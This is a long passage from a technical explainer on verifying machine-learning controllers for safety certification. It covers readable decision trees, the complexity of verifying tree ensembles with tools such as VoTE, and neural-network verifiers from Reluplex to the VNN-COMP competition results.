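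Their last question is hard even for trees, but a related one is easier. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) shows that a computer can find, in polynomial time, the smallest set of inputs that determines a tree's output in every case. Engineers could use this to check whether a controller needs all its sensors.

### A readable rule can still be wrong

Like any learned threshold, the 40 °C in leaf 3's requirement came from the data and may have no other justification. If a battery specialist cannot supply one, the applicant could treat the requirement like any other added during design, which under DO-178C goes to the safety engineers for review. That would be practical for the battery tree's four thresholds, but not for thousands.

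Engineers can also check the training records behind each leaf. Leaf 4 originally extended to 100 °C only because training had added no test that capped its temperature range. If all its training records were below 75 °C, the tree would have had an output for a battery at 90 °C with no examples to support it. A table listing each leaf's region next to the range of its training records would reveal such gaps.

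The number of test records in each leaf limits what engineers can conclude about the tree's error rate there. If 30 independent records fall in a leaf and the tree gets them all right, the engineers can rule out only error rates above about 10% in that leaf, with 95% confidence. A separate bound for each leaf is more informative than an average over the whole domain, but rare conditions, which are often the dangerous ones, will have the fewest records.

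### When a tree is too large to read

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that controlled simulated machines. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 leaves and found that such trees often remain too complex for people to understand. At five minutes per leaf, reviewing a full-sized tree would take about 85 hours, and the reviewer would still have to understand how the leaves work together.

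A tree that balanced a pole on a cart grew far larger than the task required, and Ringer and Tokic pruned it to six leaves without losing performance. In the harder task of landing a simulated spacecraft, the tree with 1,024 leaves achieved about 90% of the network's score, while one pruned to 32 leaves achieved 78%.

Engineers care about a controller's size because they need to understand it. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) argue that engineers will hardly accept a controller they cannot understand, because they have to maintain it, adapt it and argue for it during certification. They propose predicate decision diagrams, which store repeated parts of a tree only once. In half of their cases, the diagrams were no larger than the trees. A diagram can also be larger than a tree, because every path has to apply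 its tests in the same order, which can add tests that the tree would not need.

A tree that is too large to read may still be easy to verify. The applicant can prove that a tree with a million leaves meets each safety requirement, but then has to rely on verification software instead of human reviewers, and must qualify that software as a tool. The proofs also cover only the written requirements, whereas a person reading a small tree may notice a dangerous rule that nobody thought to prohibit.

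### Tests that do not affect the outcome

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) argue that a path through a tree may not be a good explanation of its output, because the path often includes inputs that make no difference to that output. They found at least one such input on an average of 32% of paths in trees from a commercial tool designed to produce interpretable models, and 47% in trees from an older program.

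Optimal learners also produce trees with irrelevant inputs on some paths. Izza and colleagues found them on 55% to 75% of the paths in published examples of small trees from these learners. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) includes a textbook tree with only two tests, where one of the three paths contains an irrelevant test.

For some functions, every decision tree has a path with more tests than are needed to explain its result. Suppose an alarm must sound if any of m sensors detects smoke. Whatever order a tree tests the sensors in, on one path the first m − 1 sensors are clear and the last detects smoke. That path contains m tests, although the last sensor's reading alone is enough to explain the alarm.

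The repair to the battery tree created an irrelevant input of this kind. The path to the new leaf tests whether T is above 60, whether r is at most 1 and whether T is above 80. Above 80 °C the output is CUT whatever the value of r, but an investigator reading this path might think the slow rise in temperature contributed to the cut-off.

Izza and colleagues remove irrelevant inputs from a path by dropping each input in turn and leaving it out if no path to a different output becomes possible. This took an average of 0.06 seconds for each of the commercial tool's trees. For the new battery leaf, the method produces "if T is above 80, output CUT", which is the exact rule the safety engineers asked for.

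Their measure counts inputs rather than individual tests, so it misses some unnecessary tests. On the path to leaf 3, both T and r matter, but the test at 60 °C does not, because the controller cuts off any battery that is above 40 °C and warming faster than 5 °C per minute.

Irrelevant tests are less serious for certification than for explanation, because they make a requirement narrower than it could be but not false. Removing these tests makes some requirements overlap, so the structure no longer makes it obvious that exactly one applies to each input. An applicant could keep the full paths as requirements for the programmer and give investigators the shorter versions.

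### Retraining and repair

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) explains why decision trees are unstable. Many trees with different structures are often almost equally accurate, so a few new records can change which one is best. In the paper's example, a hospital retrains a model as it collects more patient records, and the new tree may look so different that doctors stop trusting it.

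To measure such changes, they match the old tree's paths with the new tree's and add up the differences. For each numerical input, they divide the changes in a path's lower and upper limits by twice the input's full range. For example, moving the upper limit of leaf 1 in the battery tree from 60 to 62 °C would add 2 / (2 × 120), or about 0.008. A change in a path's output adds a separate penalty, which can be much larger.

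Bertsimas and Digalakis then use this distance to choose stable trees from a larger collection. In six medical case studies, stability improved by 38% on average, while predictive power fell by 4.6%. That helps, but a more stable tree can still change when engineers retrain it.

An approved tree does not change, so instability matters only when engineers replace it. A computer can then quickly repeat all the proofs. It can also intersect the leaves of the old tree with those of the new one and list every region where their outputs differ. If the two trees look different but disagree only in a small region, reviewers can focus on it. They may still have to read all the new requirements, because the programmer will write new code from them.

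Engineers can sometimes correct a fault by editing the tree instead of retraining it, as they did with leaf 4. That edit changed the controller's output only where T is above 80 and r is at most 1, which is one sixtieth of the domain. Retraining a neural network to correct the same fault could change its output anywhere.

After editing the tree, the engineers should repeat every proof, add the sixth coverage test and measure accuracy again. They can reuse the old test records if nobody looked at them when choosing the repair, since a proof exposed the fault. If any of those records are labelled REDUCE at 90 °C, either the labels or the safety requirement must be wrong, and someone has to find out which.

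Ringer and Tokic offer a useful way to track such edits. Their pruning program reruns the controller after each change, accepts the change only if performance stays within a set tolerance, and records it. For a safety function, average performance would be a poor test by itself, because it may barely change when the output changes in a rare but dangerous case. An applicant could accept an edit only if every safety proof succeeds.

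The engineers also need to find out why training produced the fault. If the training data contained no hot batteries with a steady temperature, splitting leaf 4 corrects only the error that a written requirement exposed. Other leaves may also cover inputs that were missing from the data and that no written requirement addresses.

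## How are forests and boosted trees verified, and when does it become intractable?

Engineers often combine trees because a single tree must be very large to describe a complicated boundary, and a large tree tends to fit noise in its training data. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe ensembles as a remedy for this overfitting. In a random forest, some of the trees' errors cancel out, and a boosted ensemble can describe a complicated boundary with many shallow trees.

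An ensemble lacks much of what made the battery tree easy to certify. Each leaf only contributes a score, so it can't serve as a low-level requirement, and nobody can read the output off a single path. Properties that a reviewer could check by reading the small tree therefore have to be proved for the ensemble. Proving them is also harder than for a single tree, because a verifier must consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree.

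### Combinations of leaves

Suppose two decision trees, each with a single test, determine whether to cut off a battery based only on its temperature T. The first tree scores −1 if T is at most 60 and +2 otherwise. The second scores −1 if T is at most 50 and +0.5 otherwise. The controller adds the scores and outputs CUT if the sum is positive.

| First tree | Second tree | Temperatures | Sum | Output |
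|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (T ≤ 60) | −1 (T ≤ 50) | T ≤ 50 | −2 | No cut-off |
| −1 (T ≤ 60) | +0.5 (T > 50) | 50 < T ≤ 60 | −0.5 | No cut-off |
| +2 (T > 60) | −1 (T ≤ 50) | None | +1 | Impossible |
| +2 (T > 60) | +0.5 (T > 50) | T > 60 | +2.5 | CUT |

The safety engineers require a cut-off whenever T is above 55 °C. The ensemble fails this requirement between 55 and 60 °C, where the trees' scores sum to −0.5. This failure can't be found by checking either tree alone. At 58 °C the second tree's score counts towards cutting off the battery and the first tree's counts against it, so the result depends on the size of the two scores.

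Verifiers also need to discard the impossible combination in the third row. Suppose another rule requires the sum to be at least 2 whenever the output is CUT, to leave a margin. The ensemble meets this requirement, but a verifier that kept the third row would report a false alarm.

An ensemble of B trees with d tests on every path has up to 2^(d×B) combinations of leaves, taking one leaf from each tree. For 25 trees of depth 10, that is 2²⁵⁰, or about 10⁷⁵. Many of these combinations are usually impossible, because paths in different trees often set contradictory conditions on the same inputs. Verification is feasible when a tool can rule out large groups of combinations without listing them.

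### Why no known method is fast for every ensemble

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether an ensemble's sum can ever be positive is NP-complete. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into an ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds, where a clause is three conditions joined by "or".

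For a list of m clauses, the proof builds m trees, each of which tests the three conditions of one clause. The leaf where all three conditions fail scores −m, and the other leaves score +1. The scores add up to m for a choice that satisfies every clause, and to at most −m + (m − 1) = −1 for any other choice. A method that quickly verified every ensemble would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT problem, and nobody knows how to do that.

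This result is about the worst case, and the ensembles that engineers train may be much easier to verify. Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6, and a solver could find the smallest change to an image that altered the model's answer. They then trained 1,000 trees of depth 6 for the same task, on data that included deliberately misleading images, and the solver had not finished after a day. Both models had the same number of trees, so tree count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify.

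The number of inputs is a better guide to whether verification is tractable. All the thresholds in an ensemble together cut the domain into a grid, and the output is constant within each cell. An ensemble of 100 trees with 32 leaves each contains 3,100 tests. If these are split evenly between two inputs, the grid has about 2.4 million cells, and a computer can check every one. With six inputs, it has about 2 × 10¹⁶. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) proved that verification takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs. This result helps for a controller with two or three sensors, but the exponent grows with the number of inputs, so the result soon stops being useful as inputs are added.

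### How VoTE searches

VoTE, the verifier that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani developed, avoids checking cells one by one. It starts with a cheap estimate and looks more closely only where the estimate does not settle the question. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021), in *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, set out the algorithm formally. In outline:

1. Take the region of inputs that the requirement covers.
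2. Find the lowest and highest score that each tree can give there. Add up the lows and add up the highs, which gives bounds on the ensemble's output.
3. Compare the bounds with the requirement. The answer is "pass", "fail" or "unsure".
4. If it is "unsure", choose a tree and cut the region into the pieces that belong to its leaves. Discard empty pieces and return to step 2 with each of the others.
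5. Once every tree has had its turn, each piece has one exact output, so the comparison always gives a definite answer.

The requirement is to cut off the battery above 55 °C. In that region, the first tree can score −1 or +2 and the second only +0.5. The bounds on their sum are −0.5 and 2.5, which is inconclusive, so VoTE splits the region at 60 °C. It finds a sum of −0.5 between 55 and 60 °C and reports a failure. If the requirement began at 70 °C, both bounds would be 2.5 and VoTE would pass the ensemble without splitting the region.

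The method is sound because the bounds include every possible output, and complete because of the last step. It finishes one piece before starting the next, so its memory use grows only linearly with the number of trees, but its running time can still grow exponentially.

VoTE keeps the comparison in step 3 separate from the search, so an engineer can add a new kind of requirement without changing the search. This should also limit how much of the tool has to be requalified.

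### Collision warnings and handwritten digits

The original version of VoTE used the quickly computed bounds for range checks and otherwise checked every feasible combination. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani tried it on two problems. In the first, an ensemble predicts from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. They trained the models on 30,000 simulated examples. For each of 3,000 test examples, they checked whether the prediction stayed correct when every input could change by up to 0.05, on scales that mostly run from 0 to 1.

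| Ensemble | Accuracy | Test examples where the answer is robust | Time to verify all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, 20 trees, depth 10 | 90.4% | 48.9% | 56 seconds |
| Forest, 25 trees, depth 20 | 94.5% | 29.6% | 42 minutes |
| Boosted, 20 trees, depth 5 | 93.4% | 44.5% | 1 second |
| Boosted, 25 trees, depth 15 | 96.0% | 33.8% | 8.5 minutes |

The small boosted ensemble is nearly as accurate as the large forest, and VoTE checked it about 2,500 times faster. VoTE reached an answer in every case, but for most of the test examples it found that a small disturbance could produce a wrong prediction.

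Training on noisy copies of the data improved robustness somewhat but made verification much slower, and the largest forest took almost 15 hours. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani think the noise lengthened branches that had ended early, which created more combinations. They concluded from these results that the method is practical for problems with few inputs and models of up to 25 trees with depths of up to 20.

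The second problem was to recognise handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 inputs. VoTE could list all the feasible combinations for four trees of depth 10. With five trees, it had not finished when the run was stopped after 72 hours. Two trees rarely test the same pixel, so their conditions rarely conflict and hardly any combinations can be ruled out.

VoTE could still check robustness when changes were limited to one grey level inside a window of 5 × 5 pixels that slid across the image. The other 759 pixels stay fixed, so most tests in the trees have only one possible outcome. With this restriction, VoTE checked 300 boosted trees of depth 5 in 26 minutes. But fog or a dirty lens changes far more than 25 pixels, so a proof of this kind would give little assurance about a runway detector.

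In the 2021 study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked ensembles of far more than 25 trees, on a problem with few inputs. They trained 45 boosted ensembles of 200 trees each to imitate the neural networks in ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft whether to turn and how sharply. They then checked the ensembles against ten requirements that other researchers had written for those networks. Most checks took about a second per ensemble, and the slowest took about ten minutes. The newer algorithm splits a region only when its bounds are inconclusive, which probably explains much of the gain.

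Before training, every sampled example that broke one of the requirements had been replaced. The ensembles were more than 95% accurate on held-out data, but VoTE still found that four of the 40 ensembles subject to one requirement violated it. Three other requirements each applied to only one ensemble, which also violated them. A requirement can hold for every training example and still fail for inputs between them, which is a strong reason to verify the model as well as the data.

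### Other ways to search

Other verifiers answer similar questions, but they differ in what engineers are left with if the computation takes too long.

Kantchelian and colleagues use integer programming to find the input closest to a given one for which the ensemble's output changes. In integer programming, a solver minimises a quantity subject to linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers. Here the quantity is the distance between the two inputs, and each test in the trees is represented by a variable that is 0 or 1. The constraints keep the tests consistent (a temperature below 50 is also below 60), select one leaf per tree and require the output to change. This method is exact but can be very slow.

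*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula containing arithmetic. The method translates every path through the trees into a statement such as "if T is at most 60, the first score is −1", then adds the formula for the sum of the scores and the negation of the requirement. If no values satisfy all of these together, the requirement holds.

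They tested the method on a house-price model with seven inputs and 100 trees of depth 3. The solver proved one requirement in under a second. When a requirement failed, they grew a box around the counterexample until the strips next to it contained no violations, then looked for violations elsewhere. For one requirement, this took 822 solver runs and about 18 minutes. For the requirements that failed, each extra level of depth made the work 10 to 100 times slower. They put the practical limit at around 200 trees with a depth below 5.

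Together the boxes contain every violating input, plus some harmless ones, so engineers can build a filter that sends any input inside a box to separate software. For the two-tree controller, the filter would catch temperatures above 55 and up to 60 and cut off the battery directly. A reviewer could check that rule by reading it, even if the ensemble itself were unreadable.

Chen and colleagues turn the ensemble into a graph. Every leaf is a point, and a line joins two leaves if their regions overlap. Because the regions are boxes, any group in which every pair overlaps also shares a common region. Each possible combination of leaves therefore appears in the graph as a clique, a set of points that are all joined to each other. The algorithm merges a few trees at a time into larger groups. Engineers can stop it at any stage and still have a distance within which no disturbance changes the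 output. For a large boosted model of particle-physics data, this guaranteed distance was 79% of the true distance. Computing it took 1.3 seconds per example, compared with 68 minutes for integer programming.

VoTE and Silva, a tool by Ranzato and Zanella, both use abstract interpretation. They follow boxes of inputs through the trees and refine the boxes as needed. Urban and Miné report that Silva is generally faster than VoTE and copes with larger models. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani got a different result in their 2021 VoTE study, where they ran both tools on ten ensembles trained by Silva's developers, with the same limit of 60 seconds per image. VoTE was at least as fast on all ten, and on a forest of 75 trees it used 68 megabytes of memory, compared with 51 gigabytes for Silva. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani were testing their own tool, but the comparison is fairly convincing because they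 used models from Silva's developers and checked the file conversion.

VoTE uses little memory, so engineers can run many copies at once. On 32 processor cores, the time for that forest fell from 131 minutes to 5, although verification timed out on 11 more images. However, extra processors only reduce the time by a fixed factor, and adding a few trees to the forest can cancel that gain.

| Method | Result if it finishes | Result if engineers stop it early |
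|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | The smallest change that alters the output | The smallest such change found so far |
| SMT solving | A proof or a counterexample | Usually no answer |
| Clique search | The smallest change that alters the output | A distance within which no change alters the output |
| Abstract interpretation with refinement | A proof or a counterexample | A proof for the regions already settled |

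The right-hand column may matter most for certification. A clique search stopped early underestimates how much disturbance the model can tolerate, which is a safe error. An integer program stopped early can overestimate that tolerance, because there may be a closer counterexample than the best one it has found.

### Which properties are worth proving?

The easiest property to state is that the output always stays within a given range. When the leaves of a forest hold probabilities, their average must lie between 0 and 1, and VoTE can prove this from its first bounds in a fraction of a second. For boosted trees, the first bounds were too loose, so a full search was needed. It took up to two and a half hours on the collision problem and was infeasible on the digits. A range proof is little more than a sanity check for a classifier, but it would be valuable for an ensemble that sets a physical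 quantity, such as a charging current.

Monotonicity means that raising one input never lowers the output, as in the earlier requirement that a hotter battery must never get a milder response. Checking it directly on a whole model is slow. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) gives a shortcut for a boosted model that predicts sideways ground movement in earthquakes. The model adds up its trees' scores, so if no tree's score falls as shaking gets stronger, the total never falls either. The direct check took 480 seconds, while checking the 100 trees separately took less than a second each and proved the same property.

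The two-tree battery controller also passes this test, since both trees' scores rise with temperature. Failing the test doesn't prove that an ensemble isn't monotone, because one tree's rise may outweigh another's fall. The test works best when the training program forces every tree to be monotone.

Most research concerns robustness. No classifier is robust right next to its decision boundaries, so verifiers usually check robustness around the examples in a test set. These checks cover very little of the domain. In the collision problem, the 3,000 boxes around the test examples fill less than 0.1% of it, even if none overlap.

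The result also depends on which examples are in the test set. In *Beyond Robustness*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) moved every test example slightly to create 100 alternative test sets, and kept those on which the model was about as accurate as before. For one ensemble of seven trees that predicts diabetes, measured robustness ranged from 63% to 70% across the sets they kept.

Resilience has been proposed as a stricter measure than robustness. A model is resilient at a test example if it is robust there and its output is also stable under disturbance at every point in a small neighbourhood. The method first finds regions where the model is stable, without using test data, and then checks whether each example's neighbourhood lies inside them. It may miss some stable regions, so it may underestimate resilience but never overestimates it.

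One tree trained to resist disturbances had a robustness of 94% and a resilience of 79%. The resilience figure was the realistic one, because the tree's robustness was also 79% on a test set made by combining the worst of the slightly moved examples. The analysis took seconds for 9 trees and about 16 minutes for 17.

Resilience is an improvement, but it still doesn't cover inputs far from the test data. If no test example has a battery above 75 °C, neither measure would reveal that a controller fails to cut off at 90 °C. Checking a requirement on the whole region above 80 °C would reveal this, and that requirement comes directly from the hazard assessment. Urban and Miné likewise consider global properties better suited to safety-critical uses than local ones. An applicant should therefore prove the region requirements first and use robustness to assess how sensor noise affects the model.

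### Training an ensemble so that it is easy to verify

Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, change the model instead of the verifier by restricting the trees' thresholds. If a disturbance can change an input by at most k, any two trees that test the same input must use thresholds more than 2k apart. Making the trees shallower is not enough, because the hardness result largely extends to trees with a single test, at least for some ways of measuring a disturbance.

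The battery trees, whose thresholds are 50 and 60, show why this helps. Suppose the true temperature is 55 and the sensor can be wrong by 6 degrees. A reading of 49 changes the second tree's score and a reading of 61 changes the first tree's, but no reading changes both. Verification is difficult because the verifier has to detect such conflicts. If the sensor can be wrong by only 4 degrees, the conflict cannot arise, because no temperature is within 4 degrees of both thresholds.

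Under this restriction, disturbances that cause errors in different trees always involve different inputs, so they can be combined freely. For an ensemble that decides by majority vote, the verifier finds the smallest disturbance that makes each tree err and sorts these by size. It then combines the smallest ones, taking just enough to make a majority of the trees err, and checks whether the combined disturbance stays within the limit. The running time grows only slightly faster than the size of the ensemble.

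Calzavara and colleagues train such an ensemble by pruning an ordinary one until it satisfies the condition. On four public datasets, the pruned ensembles took seconds to verify and were more robust than ordinary ones. They were also less accurate on undisturbed inputs, but Calzavara and colleagues consider the drop acceptable. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the approach to boosted trees and reports state-of-the-art accuracy.

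The loss of accuracy probably depends on the number of inputs. With the battery's range of 120 degrees and a sensor error of 2 degrees, at most 30 trees could test the temperature. A task with hundreds of inputs can spread its thresholds more easily. The restriction is therefore most useful for problems with many inputs, since with few inputs it limits the model most and ordinary verifiers already work fairly well.

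Verifiable learning applies the idea behind coding standards such as MISRA C to the model itself, but it speeds up only proofs about small changes to an input. A requirement covering every temperature above 80 °C lets the input cross many thresholds, so spacing the thresholds apart doesn't make that requirement faster to verify.

### How large an ensemble can engineers verify now?

Recent work has extended the reach of verification, but *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time still grew exponentially with model size. Times ranged from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset. Boosted trees again seemed easier to verify than forests. However, the models quickest to verify were also less robust, so verification speed is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

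*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) describes a newer form of integer programming that handles larger ensembles and more than two output classes. The paper's own method measures how widespread a model's sensitivity to chosen inputs is, whereas earlier tools mostly searched for a single example. This is a harder problem, but the result could help an applicant judge whether a failed property affects a small or large part of the domain.

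For a function with few inputs, engineers can now expect to check many requirements on 100 to 200 boosted trees in seconds or minutes. For images, a proof over the whole domain failed at five trees, and larger ensembles can be verified only for small disturbances or with restricted training. Between these extremes, the number of trees does not reliably predict how long verification will take. Applicants would benefit from running the verifier while choosing the model and again after every retraining, because noisy data in the collision study lengthened a check from 42 minutes to 15 hours.

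## What can formal verification prove about a neural network?

VoTE's approach of bounding the output and splitting the inputs also works for neural networks, although a network's output can vary within a region instead of staying constant.

A proof about a network shows that for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) lies in a set Y. Engineers choose both sets. For a battery controller, X might contain every input with a temperature above 80 °C, and Y might contain every output in which CUT has the highest score. The verifier searches for an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

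The function f is the frozen network, so the proof holds regardless of the quality of the training data. It does not cover inputs outside X or any aspect of the output that Y does not restrict.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that each lie between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

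The function max(0, z), called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose the requirement is that y is at most 1.5.

Bound propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum y therefore lies between 0 and 2. This range doesn't prove the requirement, but it doesn't refute the requirement either, because y cannot reach 2. When h₁ is 1, x₁ must be 1 and x₂ must be 0, so h₂ is 0. The separate ranges for h₁ and h₂ don't include this connection.

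Branch and bound recovers the connection by splitting the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is at most 1. If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 1, so y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

For a larger network, a verifier keeps splitting the input region, as VoTE does, until the bounds show whether the property holds in each part. It also tests some inputs from each undecided part, because a single violation disproves the property and ends the search.

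The split above separated positive from negative inputs to a neuron's ReLU. A verifier can also split the network's inputs. Halving both input ranges of the small network gives four squares, and plain ranges then show that y is at most 1 in each. This works well when there are few inputs. For an image with 3,072 colour values, halving every range once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so verifiers usually split neurons for images.

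A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through otherwise, so a network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ cases. Within each case the network is a linear formula, which a standard solver can check exactly. Given enough time and exact arithmetic, splitting neurons into these cases is therefore complete for ReLU networks: it either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

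Better bounds reduce the number of splits. The leading verifiers propagate linear formulas instead of plain ranges. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never greater than (z + 1)/2, which gives

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2

h₂ ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2

Adding these cancels x₁ and x₂ and leaves y ≤ 1 without any splitting. The formulas still overestimate in places. When the two inputs are equal, for example, y is 0 but the bound is 1. In a deep network, such overestimates build up from layer to layer, and the verifier has to split to remove them.

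### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani imitated with tree ensembles. Its developers stored the best advisory for each situation in a table. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified avionics. The developers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. The networks performed as well as the table in simulation, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018).

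*Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the developers divided the problem among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

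Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this is not enough for the networks, because they could still give a wrong advisory for an input between the tested points. They built Reluplex to look for such errors.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear constraints. It represents each neuron by two variables, the values before and after the ReLU. During the search, these values may temporarily not match the ReLU function, and Reluplex repairs them one pair at a time. Only after five repairs does it split a neuron into two cases, based on the sign of the value before the ReLU. With 300 neurons there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of cases, but after splitting about a tenth of the neurons, Reluplex could often work out the signs for all the others.

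Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems, with a four-hour limit. The best general-purpose solver completed three, while Reluplex completed all eight in at most 93 seconds each. They then checked ten requirements that were more realistic.

| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 |
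| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two requirements) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
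| If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| Consistent advisories in three other regions | 1 for each | Proved |

The completed checks took about ten days of computing in total. Reluplex used ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have affected the results.

The 35 failures of the second requirement turned out to be acceptable because the requirement itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. Any software can fail a faulty requirement, but an applicant who drops a requirement after the product has failed it will have to give the authority a good reason.

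### How far verifiers have come

Researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a requirement and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving that the requirement held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It also won in 2025, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) observed that the best tools seemed to be converging on this method.

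The winner's results on six groups of problems show how much difficulty varies.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Predictor of remaining life for aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 6 minutes | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
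| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on the largest network, VGG-16, but failed to settle 77 of the 200 problems on vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and these are harder to bound. The requirements also differ, and some of those for VGG-16 let only one pixel change.

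An applicant also can't tell from the success rates what to expect, because the people who proposed the problems selected them. For the transformers and the classifiers with 100 classes, they removed problems that a simple method could solve.

The ACAS Xu results are a better measure of progress. Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours for each of its 41 proofs of the first requirement. In 2026, PyRAT, a verifier from CEA List, took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 ACAS Xu problems, which appear to be the same requirement on each network. Some of this gain comes from faster computers. Three tools, including PyRAT, settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems.

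### Can an applicant trust the verifier?

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the tools in second and third place had none. Agate, a new tool, had the most, at 955. Its developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

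The competition's total counts invalid counterexamples and false proofs together. For certification, a false proof is more serious because it could allow a dangerous network into an aircraft, whereas an invalid counterexample wastes an engineer's time.

False proofs are also harder to detect. Unless the organisers know the right answer beforehand, they can reject a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported that all 200 requirements for the vision transformers held, while the winner proved only 123. The proposers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so ACT may be much better than its rivals at transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. ACT had ten answers marked incorrect on other problems.

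Another tool, SobolBox, reports that a requirement holds if sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer states that this method is not sound, but SobolBox still received full marks on 60 aircraft-taxiing problems because its answers happened to agree with those of the sound tools. A competition score is therefore weak evidence for tool qualification.

Vibecheck, the tool in second place, settled 3,108 problems with no answers marked as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues report that its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so an applicant would struggle to qualify it on the basis of a conventional development process.

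A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a checker in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, with a formal proof that it is sound. Under the usual rules for tools, the applicant could then qualify the checker and leave the verifier unqualified, whoever or whatever wrote it. The organisers of VNN-COMP would like to require such proofs eventually, but do not yet.

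### There is no formula for a runway

The most serious objection to verifying a runway detector is that a proof needs the sets X and Y, and nobody can define the set of images that contain a runway. If engineers could write down which combinations of pixels make a runway, they could program the detector by hand and would not need a neural network. A faster verifier would not solve this problem, because the property to be proved would still be undefined.

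Researchers have three main replies, each of which replaces the missing definition with something that can be written down.

The most common is local robustness, in which the verifier proves robustness around one labelled image at a time. If x is the labelled image and no colour value may change by more than ε, the requirement is

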